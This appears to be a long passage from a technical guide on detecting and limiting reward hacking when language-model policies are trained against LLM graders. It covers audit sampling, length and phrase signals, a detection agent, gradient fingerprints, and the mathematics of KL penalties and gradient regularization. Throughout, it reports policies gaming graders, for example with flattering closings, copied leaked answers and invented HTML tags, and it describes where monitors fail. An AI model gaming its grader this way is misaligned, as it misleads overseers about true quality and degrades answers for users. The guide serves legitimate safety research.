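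Human labels can also mislead a team that uses the same ones to tune a grader and to test it. The September 2026 report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes the code grader whose agreement fell from 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning to 51.9% on all 54. If it matched 12 of the first 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Senior engineers scored only the first 15, and a model tuned to imitate their scores labeled the rest, so some of the drop may come from that model's errors. With so few human labels, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%, even without any tuning.

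The developers revised the grading instructions repeatedly to make the grader less lenient. Agreement on the full set started at 46.3% and didn't improve over four revisions. It rose, from 42.6% to 51.9%, only when they kept the rubric the same and required the grader to write its reasons before its score. A team that calibrates a grader against human labels should keep some of those labels unseen until the final version, and test changes to the procedure as well as to the wording.

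### Where people are wrong in the same direction

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. But readers can favor answers that sound confident, run long or agree with them, whether or not the content is better. If the training grader and the readers both reward a confident tone, comparing their scores will miss part of the inflation, as happens when an audit grader shares the training grader's bias. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

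Training in the medical run made the answers longer and therefore harder to check, as well as less accurate. At about six characters per word and 240 words per minute, the average answer took a minute and a half to read before training and four minutes afterward. A reader with three minutes per output could read an early answer and look something up, but couldn't finish a late one. A team can allow time in proportion to length, or have readers check a few randomly chosen claims from each answer.

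Extra time may not help a reader who lacks the knowledge to judge a specialist claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The model grader gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while an expert gave it 1. A reader who couldn't follow the code could have judged only its style, and might well have agreed with the model. Such outputs need an expert, and other readers need a "can't tell" option so that the team doesn't count their guesses as approval.

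A data pipeline can also turn correct human judgments into wrong labels. The same report describes one that marked contract clauses as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even when the reviewer had commented that the clause broke the rules. An automated optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match the false labels. Reading a few of the reviewers' original comments would have exposed the error.

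A team can estimate how much its readers miss by planting known exploits among the outputs. If readers flag 10 of 20, their recognition rate is about 50%, with a standard error of about 11 points, and the team can use that rate in the sample-size formula. The test covers only the kinds of exploit that someone thought to plant.

### Noticing what nobody thought to measure

Every automated check described so far looks for something specified in advance, even if only a disagreement between two graders. A person can read an answer and ask why it is written that way. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs after both the training and audit scores had risen, and learned that their policy was misleading its judges. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o was slightly off (described in a later section).

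*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case from prompt optimization, where no weights changed. An optimizer rewrote a code grader's prompt and replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without any scores, and the software silently entered a 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because human scores tended to lie near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt as the best candidate. Only a human audit caught the failure. Nobody had measured whether the grader was still producing scores, but their absence was obvious to anyone who read its output.

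Written criteria can keep readers from noticing exploits the team hasn't anticipated, because they direct attention to what the team already suspects. A team can therefore begin each spot check by asking readers what the answers from late in the run have in common that the early ones lack, and share the criteria only after the readers have written down their replies.

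## Warning signs in the training run itself

Readers and audit graders check a few hundred answers at a time, but a run generates thousands between checks and stores each one with its score. A team can also examine the policy, for example by calculating the probability it assigns to a given answer. The team can track signals from the stored answers and the policy without running a second grader at every step, but most of these signals also change when training is going well.

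### Answer length

If a grader mostly rewards things to include, a longer answer has more chances to earn credit, so exploitation should make answers longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a typical pattern in which median length climbs steadily, often over steps 100 to 200, while correctness stays flat. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) generated per correct answer then rises. If 60% of answers are correct and the average length goes from 300 to 450 tokens, that number rises from 500 to 750.

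Answers grew longer in all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, they became 4.1 times as long on medical prompts and 2.4 times as long on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long. Answers grew more with the weaker grader in each domain, but no single growth threshold would separate the two graders, because answers grew more in the stronger grader's medical run than in the weaker grader's science run.

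In the medical run with the strong grader, the answers nearly tripled in length, which was a reason to read them. The score gap did not indicate that judges without the rubric would prefer the untrained model.

Answers can grow longer for reasons unrelated to the grader. *What Broke & Why* attributes its cases of length growth to the way the update averaged over tokens, which favored longer answers. The fix was to change the averaging and cap the length, so a team should check how its update averages over tokens before attributing longer answers to the grader.

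### Repeated phrases

Training spreads whatever the accepted answers have in common, which often includes wording. In two of the CHERRL runs, the policy increasingly wrote "feel free" in its closing lines or used the word "empower". A program can find such wording without a preset list of phrases by counting how many answers contain each short phrase and comparing the counts with those from the first training steps.

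Ten steps of 256 answers each give 2,560 answers. If the share of answers containing a phrase rises from 1% to 3% between two such blocks, the increase is about five standard errors, assuming the answers are independent. The threshold has to be that strict because the program tests so many phrases. Among 100,000 phrases, about 135 would rise by three standard errors by chance, but almost none would rise by five. The count should include phrases that were absent at the start because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a policy that rarely exploits a loophole at first may still discover it and amplify it quickly.

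Useful habits spread the same way. A medical policy that learns to say when to call a doctor will repeat that wording too, so phrase counts can only identify phrases to investigate. They also miss exploits that have no fixed wording. Self-praise in CHERRL took many forms, and Wang and colleagues report that reading the high-scoring answers was more useful than word statistics for finding it.

Repetition inside a single answer is easier to interpret. According to *What Broke & Why*, when the reward depends on surface features such as length or keywords, the policy may drift into loops or nonsense while the reward stays flat or climbs. A program can measure the share of each answer's phrases that occur more than once. Because code and tables normally contain repetition, the program should compare answers to the same kind of prompt.

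### Jumps in reward and loss of variety

An exploit that spreads quickly makes the average reward jump. When the share of HealthBench answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, the bonus of 0.5 added 0.20 to the average reward, or about 0.056 every five steps. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, a rise of that size between consecutive five-step averages is almost five standard errors. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, which added less than 0.002 every five steps. Comparing 50-step averages would make this slower rise measurable, but ordinary improvement over 50 steps looks the same.

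Legitimate learning can also cause a jump, such as when a policy learns the answer format that a checker requires. A team can read 20 answers from either side of the jump to see what changed.

Answers become less varied as more of them follow one pattern. A team can measure this by comparing answers to the same prompt or by counting the groups in which every answer received the same reward. Ordinary training also reduces variety, as it did in one of Haosen Wang's pairings. Groups with identical rewards become common whether every answer exploits the grader or every answer is right.

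### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, that looks for changes of this kind and investigates them. It receives the rubric and the step number, prompt, answer and score for each training output. It doesn't receive the clean score, the bonus or any hint about which feature earns the bonus.

The agent reads answers from early and late checkpoints and proposes a feature that might explain the difference. It writes and runs small programs to count the feature at checkpoints in between, narrows the search to the steps where the count rises, and checks high-scoring answers from those steps. If no explanation passes these checks, it should finish without an alert. Otherwise, it reports an onset step and its evidence. In one trace from the HealthBench run with rewarded words, it sampled the whole run, noticed the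 "feel free" closings, measured how common they were, and placed the onset at step 91, which matched the reference rule.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a monitor that judged single checkpoints. The monitor looked at three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the errors summed over the six CHERRL runs with exploitation. The range runs from the earliest to the latest onset across the 12 threshold pairs.

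| Detector | Total distance from onset, in steps | Total distance from range, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
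| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version's total error was 120 steps, of which 82 came from the layout run. Exploitation grew so gradually in that run that the estimate of step 383 still fell within the range. In the other five runs, its estimates were off by 4 to 16 steps. The monitor missed the exploitation in all three HealthBench runs, with or without scores. A friendly closing line looks normal in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when it is far more common than before.

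The agent was better at finding when the behavior changed than at naming the cause. It called the rewarded words on HealthBench "length inflation", even though it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. It also needed many comparisons. When Wang and colleagues limited it to a few investigative steps, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, when the behavior was already obvious.

These results don't show that the agent can stop a run in time. It worked on complete logs, so it could identify the exploit from late answers, where it was common, and then trace it backward. Near the onset of exploitation in a live run, only about a fifth of the latest checkpoint's answers would contain the feature. The rate of false alarms is also unknown, because Wang and colleagues left out the two CHERRL runs in which exploitation never began. One investigation cost about five cents, so running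 the agent on the growing log every ten steps of a 500-step live run would cost around $2.50.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses the probabilities the policy assigns. During training, the policy receives only the prompt, while the grader also receives the rubric. If training works, the policy should learn to write the answers it would have written with the rubric. If it instead learns to trigger the grader's errors, its answers should stop getting closer to those rubric-informed answers.

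To measure this, a team puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, tells the policy to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how probable each answer is, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt. For $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right)$$

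where each $\ell$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by its number of tokens. Without this division, long answers would dominate the average.

The gap is normally negative because the policy generates the answers with the rubric in view, which makes them more probable with the rubric than without it. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is then −0.30, so a typical token is 74% as probable without the rubric as with it ($e^{-0.30} = 0.74$). If later training brings the averages to −0.80 and −0.90, the gap shrinks to −0.10 and the relative probability rises to 90%.

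Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two series that both climb early in a run will correlate strongly whatever happens later, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap reached its highest point in the middle of training and then leveled off or fell. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept closing to the end. Its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's in every run, whereas the training grader's own score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. (A later section covers using this peak to choose a stopping step.)

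The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two runs with the weak grader. The panel's score for the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 on medical prompts and between 0.65 and 0.69 on science prompts, well above that for the ordinary answers. Length didn't explain the result either. In each domain, answers got longer by a greater amount with the weak grader than with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak grader.

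A plateau shows only that the policy has stopped getting closer to its rubric-guided answers. This can happen without exploitation, for example when the policy has learned all it can from the training prompts. The signal also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers as worse.

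Measuring the gap requires generating 3,000 answers per checkpoint, but no calls to an outside grader. The medical runs generated about 2,100 training answers per step, so measuring it every 25 steps adds about 6% to the number of answers.

### Gradient fingerprints

Some exploits leave little trace in the text a policy writes. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Songtao Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics and code problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt, for example as a problem number. A policy could copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it. A third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where a guess could earn the reward.

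Their method starts from an answer's gradient, the change to the model's weights that would make the answer more probable. They expected copied and reasoned answers to have different gradients because the model computes them differently. Full gradients are too large to compare, so they calculated them for small sets of added weights in five layers and compressed each one to 1,024 numbers, the fingerprint. An algorithm sorted the fingerprints into two clusters. A language model acting as an expert read 16 answers from the center of each cluster to decide which cluster contained the exploits. Each answer then received the score

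$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{exploit}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{exploit}}} + e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}}$$

where each $d$ is the squared distance from the answer's fingerprint to the center of that cluster. A score near 1 indicates exploitation.

To label the mathematics and code answers independently, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. If the policy then failed, it had been relying on the leak. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection. On both logic and code, fingerprints scored about 0.8, and TRACE, which checks how early in its reasoning the policy can give the accepted answer, scored about 0.6. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on code.

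On mathematics, they also tried clustering other representations of the same answers:

| Training step | Fingerprints | Model's internal activations | Summary of the text's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Answer length would not have helped identify the exploiting answers. They were longer than the honest ones at step 5, averaging 1,538 characters against 1,461, but shorter at step 10. Gradient size didn't clearly separate the two groups either.

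Detection collapsed at step 20, when 92% of answers were exploits, because the algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size. The algorithm would probably have the same problem early in a run, when only a few percent of answers are exploits. At step 5 of the mathematics run, exploits already made up 109 of the 370 answers compared.

The cluster labels can also be falsely reassuring. At step 75 on code, the expert model classified every answer it read from the "honest" cluster as honest, but the honest share was only 59% according to the test with wrong hints. The reported runtime is 2.8 minutes per answer, or 14 hours for 300 answers processed one at a time. None of the three tasks used a rubric grader, so it isn't known whether answers that exploit a grader's bias toward a certain layout have a distinctive fingerprint.

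In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploitation by comparing a finished model with its starting model. They train a scoring model to tell the two models' answers apart, then find which internal features raise the score unusually far on known exploits. This detector ranked a random exploit above a random ordinary answer 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for a detector that flagged answers by their training reward. A high reward is therefore a weak sign on its own. The method needs examples of the exploit in advance, so it is better suited to searching a late checkpoint for known problems than to early warning.

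### Which signals move before the score gap

None of these studies measured all the signals on the same runs, but their results suggest a rough order in which the signals appear. The earliest may be a change in what the policy can predict about its grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) probed policies for the ability to judge whether an answer is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and reason about cases where the two differ. This ability developed before sustained exploitation. While visible exploitation was still rare, the probe's score predicted when sustained exploitation would begin and how severe it would be. However, the ability persisted when a reward for true quality suppressed the exploitation, so a high score can be a false alarm.

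Phrase counts can also reveal a problem before the score gap does, because they use every training answer. With CHERRL's bonus of 0.5, a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of answers containing the phrase widens the gap by only 0.01, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.024 in the earlier example with 300 audit answers. Answer length may also change early, but whether it changes before the gap does depends on what the grader rewards.

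Reward jumps only after the score gap has appeared. The gap was already about 0.10 when the rewarded words, then in 20% of answers, began to spread quickly. Loss of variety shows up later still, because two answers resemble each other only if both contain the exploit. If answers contain it independently, both answers in a pair will have it 4% of the time when 20% of answers do, and 36% of the time when 60% do.

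The self-internalization gap also lags. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score had almost stopped rising by step 150, but the gap didn't peak until step 250. With measurements every 25 steps, a team that waits for two lower values to confirm the peak would recognize it at step 300. The signal is useful where a panel is too expensive, but a team that can run a small audit every ten steps would probably see the problem sooner.

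## Penalizing distance from the starting model

KL anchoring balances the reward at every update against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. Unlike acting on warning signs, it needs no decision during the run. Developers use it because they assume a grader is most reliable on answers like those the starting model writes.

### The penalty and how training estimates it

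With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

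The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. If each answer the policy writes is three times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training uses the answers it samples to estimate the divergence. The reference model also processes each sampled answer, and the program computes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for every token. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum of these log ratios is the log ratio for the whole answer.

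The simplest estimate for a token is the log ratio, $\ell = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is correct on average but negative for tokens that the policy favors less than the reference model does. The original version of GRPO uses $e^{-\ell} + \ell - 1$ instead, which has the same average and never falls below zero. For example, the policy might give three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The log ratio is 1.10 for the first token and −0.69 for each of the others. The GRPO estimate is 0.43 for the first and 0.31 for each of the others. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimates average 0.38 nats.

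### What the penalty does to a biased feature

The objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must change the reward and the penalty by the same amount. This means that $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every answer, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

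If a grader adds a bonus to answers with a certain feature, and the feature is otherwise unrelated to the score, the odds of the feature rise by a factor of $e^{\text{bonus}/\beta}$. The table shows the effect of a bonus of 0.5, the size used in most CHERRL runs:

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Feature at 1% before training | Feature at 0.01% before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 69% |
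| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |

With a weight of 0.1, the policy stops at 60% because the penalty grows faster than the bonus beyond that point. At 60%, the bonus adds 0.295 to the average reward and the penalty subtracts 0.209, for a net gain of 0.086. At 99%, the bonus would add 0.49 and the penalty would subtract 0.45, for a net gain of 0.04.

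The same calculation applies to real improvements. If honest reasoning also raises the score by 0.5 and appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, a weight of 0.5 holds it at 2.7% too. Raising the weight to suppress the biased feature therefore equally suppresses any improvement that earns the same reward and is just as rare in the starting model's answers.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. A weight of 0.1 is much weaker for a grader that scores from 0 to 9 than for one that scores from 0 to 1. GRPO removes this dependence by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this again changes the balance between reward and penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a weight of 0.1 acts roughly like a weight of 0.03 on the original rewards. The bonus then multiplies the odds by about 17 million instead of 148, and the feature appears in practically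 every answer.

### Large changes at a small distance

Moving an opening phrase from 1% to 99% of answers, with everything after it unchanged, costs

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats per answer}$$

A policy that opens nearly every answer with the same phrase would be about 4.4 nats from the reference model, or 0.011 nats per token over a 400-token answer. A policy that had improved its wording throughout, moving an average of 0.05 nats per token, would be 20 nats away. The first policy would look far safer if judged by distance alone.

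A policy can also drop much of its behavior while adding little KL divergence. If it stops writing half of what the reference model would have written and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL divergence from the reference is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. KL anchoring therefore limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it toward better answers. A low KL reading can't rule out exploitation, particularly through the short phrases and closing lines that appeared in the planted-bias experiments.

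### How true quality changes with distance

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" grader, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold grader.

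They did this with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the output distribution about 5.9 nats.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting policy's score set to zero. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the fitted coefficients, which differ between the two methods, the curves and their peaks are:

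| Method | Gold score | Distance $d$ at the peak | Peak score | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ | $a/b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(a - b\ln d)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning falls back to zero gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, compared with four times for best-of-$n$. The reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold very near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

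Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. The distance at which the score peaks grows exponentially with $a/b$, so a modest change in $b$ moves the peak a long way. With $a = 1$, for example, reducing $b$ from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the peak score from 1.8 to 2.2. A safe distance for one grader may therefore be far too large or too small for another. The safe distance also depends on the optimization method, because reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar score.

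Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping the run early would, but it didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. A later section covers choosing the step at which to stop.

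At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the policy's score from the training grader but not from the gold grader, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth in KL even when the explicit penalty is zero.

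### Errors with no upper limit

For some graders, no penalty weight is high enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies graders whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. If these errors make the scores heavy-tailed too, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite, so the formula for the best policy has no solution at any weight.

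Their proof builds a policy that almost always behaves like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If the grader's score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ under the reference model, only one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 1.5, yet its divergence from the reference model is only about 0.013 nats. Choosing rarer answers with higher scores gives the same gain at a smaller distance. Because the policy still writes ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, its average true quality barely changes.

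With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the same strategy fails. If 0.1% of the model's answers scored above 1,000, its average score would rise by about 1.0, but its KL divergence from the reference model would also rise by about 1.0 nat, because the reference model almost never writes such answers. Seeking still higher scores wouldn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

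Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that the larger model scored unusually high. Giving the best of these in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a sequence that raises the reward more, since there are far too many possible sequences to check.

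A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, so this failure doesn't apply to the rubric graders in earlier sections. Those graders fail because of the ordinary bias in the table above, where a bonus of 0.5 was enough to cause failure.

Light tails alone don't make anchoring safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the grader is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Selecting for extreme scores then selects middling answers, because only their scores can be greatly inflated by error.

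### Where the grader is reliable

Even with a light-tailed grader, the region near the starting model may not match the region where the grader is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and smaller reward models trained on a gold model's labels. They gave each reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. They count an answer as unsupported if it contains a token that is impossible in its context according to this output.

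They paired answers from throughout training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts and checked whether the reward model preferred the same one as the gold model. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the supported pairs but only 58.1% of the unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported answers grew as training continued.

Dai and colleagues then penalized unsupported tokens instead of distance. The gold score kept rising at KL distances where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty, whatever the weight of that penalty. A KL limit can therefore exclude answers that the grader would score correctly and allow nearby answers that it would score incorrectly.

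This method needs a grader whose training data defines the region, which a language model prompted with a rubric doesn't have in the same sense. It also assumes that the grader learned the right preferences from that data. Fluent solutions with a small arithmetic mistake could closely resemble the training data and still get high scores they don't deserve, as they did in Haosen Wang's runs.

### Why developers drop the penalty

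*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability. The penalty slows learning and requires running the reference model on every answer. When the grader is a rule that compares results with an answer key, developers often consider it accurate enough to let the policy move further from the starting model. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when a language model supplies the reward.

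Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show both the cost and the benefit. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule or from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
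|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's performance by about eight points. With the judge, the larger policy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but reached 55.5% with one. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty improved the smaller policy's performance with the judge by 3.5 points, which was within the variation between its three runs. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run.

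The formula for the best policy helps explain why the KL penalty didn't fully protect accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05 and rescaled the judge's scores to a range from 0 to 2. If the rescaling was linear, one extra point from the judge added 0.5 to the reward, enough to multiply a pattern's odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum. They took the 0.05 weight from other experiments without tuning it, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization.

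Liu and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting the judges that scored answers directly. They omitted it from their main runs because it didn't improve results. The evidence therefore supports anchoring as a partial defense in some judge-rewarded runs, but it doesn't justify reducing auditing.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Gradient regularization, the method in the table's last column, replaces the limit on distance with a limit on how steeply the reward changes as the model's weights change. For a policy with average reward $J$, training maximizes

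$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\nabla J\rVert$ is the gradient norm, the size of the gradient that drives each update.

The argument is that two similar answers usually have similar true quality, so if the grader gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. At a sharp peak of the reward, a small change in the policy's weights would lose much of the score, and a policy there is more likely to be relying on such an error. Penalizing the gradient steers training toward flatter regions, where such errors are rarer.

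The program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights very slightly along it, calculates a second gradient on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. On mathematics problems, this correction raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularization also did better than a KL penalty when both were tuned. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset with learned reward models and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the results with reference answers. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. GPT-4.1 Nano had also labeled the reward model's training data, so this comparison wouldn't reveal any of GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases.

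The gradient norm can also serve as a warning sign, and it is easy to monitor because training already computes the gradient. In a judge-rewarded run without regularization, the norm rose as exploitation began and true accuracy fell. In another experiment that used a reward model for summaries, the norm fell together with the reward model's error on the policy's current answers. However, the norm in that experiment also jumped whenever the reward was rising quickly, so a rise isn't specific to exploitation.

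A low norm doesn't prove that a run is safe. Ackermann and colleagues caution that a grader could have a region that is both flat and wrong, where the norm would mislead the team and the penalty might even encourage exploitation. They didn't observe this and knew of no such grader. But GRPO has a similar problem. The gradient from the reward vanishes once a grader accepts every answer in a group, as the near-miss checker of Egashira and colleagues almost always did, so the norm would be lowest once the model was exploiting the grader in every answer.

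### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model holds the policy back more and more as the policy improves. Some developers therefore periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero each time.

By the formula for the best policy, each round of training multiplies the odds of a biased feature again. Ackermann and colleagues show that $k$ rounds with weight $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with weight $\beta/k$:

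$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With a bonus of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, a feature that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% after the first round, then 6.9%, 17%, 36% and, after the fifth, 60%. A weight of 0.1 without resets would also have led to 60%. If the team measured KL only against the latest reference, the readings would look small throughout, so it should also keep measuring the distance from the original model.

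Real runs stop before reaching the optimum, and in those runs resets did better than the formula suggests. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, resets every 200 steps raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with and without them. Ackermann and colleagues also compared two setups, one with a weight of 0.3 and resets, the other with a fixed weight of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the training grader's scores were similar, but the gold scores were clearly higher with resets. They attribute this to the long training in each round, which continues after the reward levels off and settles in flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

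Resets are riskier once exploitation has begun. If a biased feature has reached 60% of answers and the team then removes the grader's bonus for it, a penalty tied to the original model pulls the rate back toward 1%. But if the team has already reset the reference, the new reference also has the feature in 60% of its answers. The corrected grader neither rewards nor penalizes the feature, so the best policy under the new objective keeps it at 60%. A team that uses resets therefore needs to audit each checkpoint before making it the reference.

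## Early stopping and returning to an earlier checkpoint

Every training step gives the policy another chance to learn the grader's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose before it fell, so a team that notices the peak can stop training and use the checkpoint from that point.

### The rule

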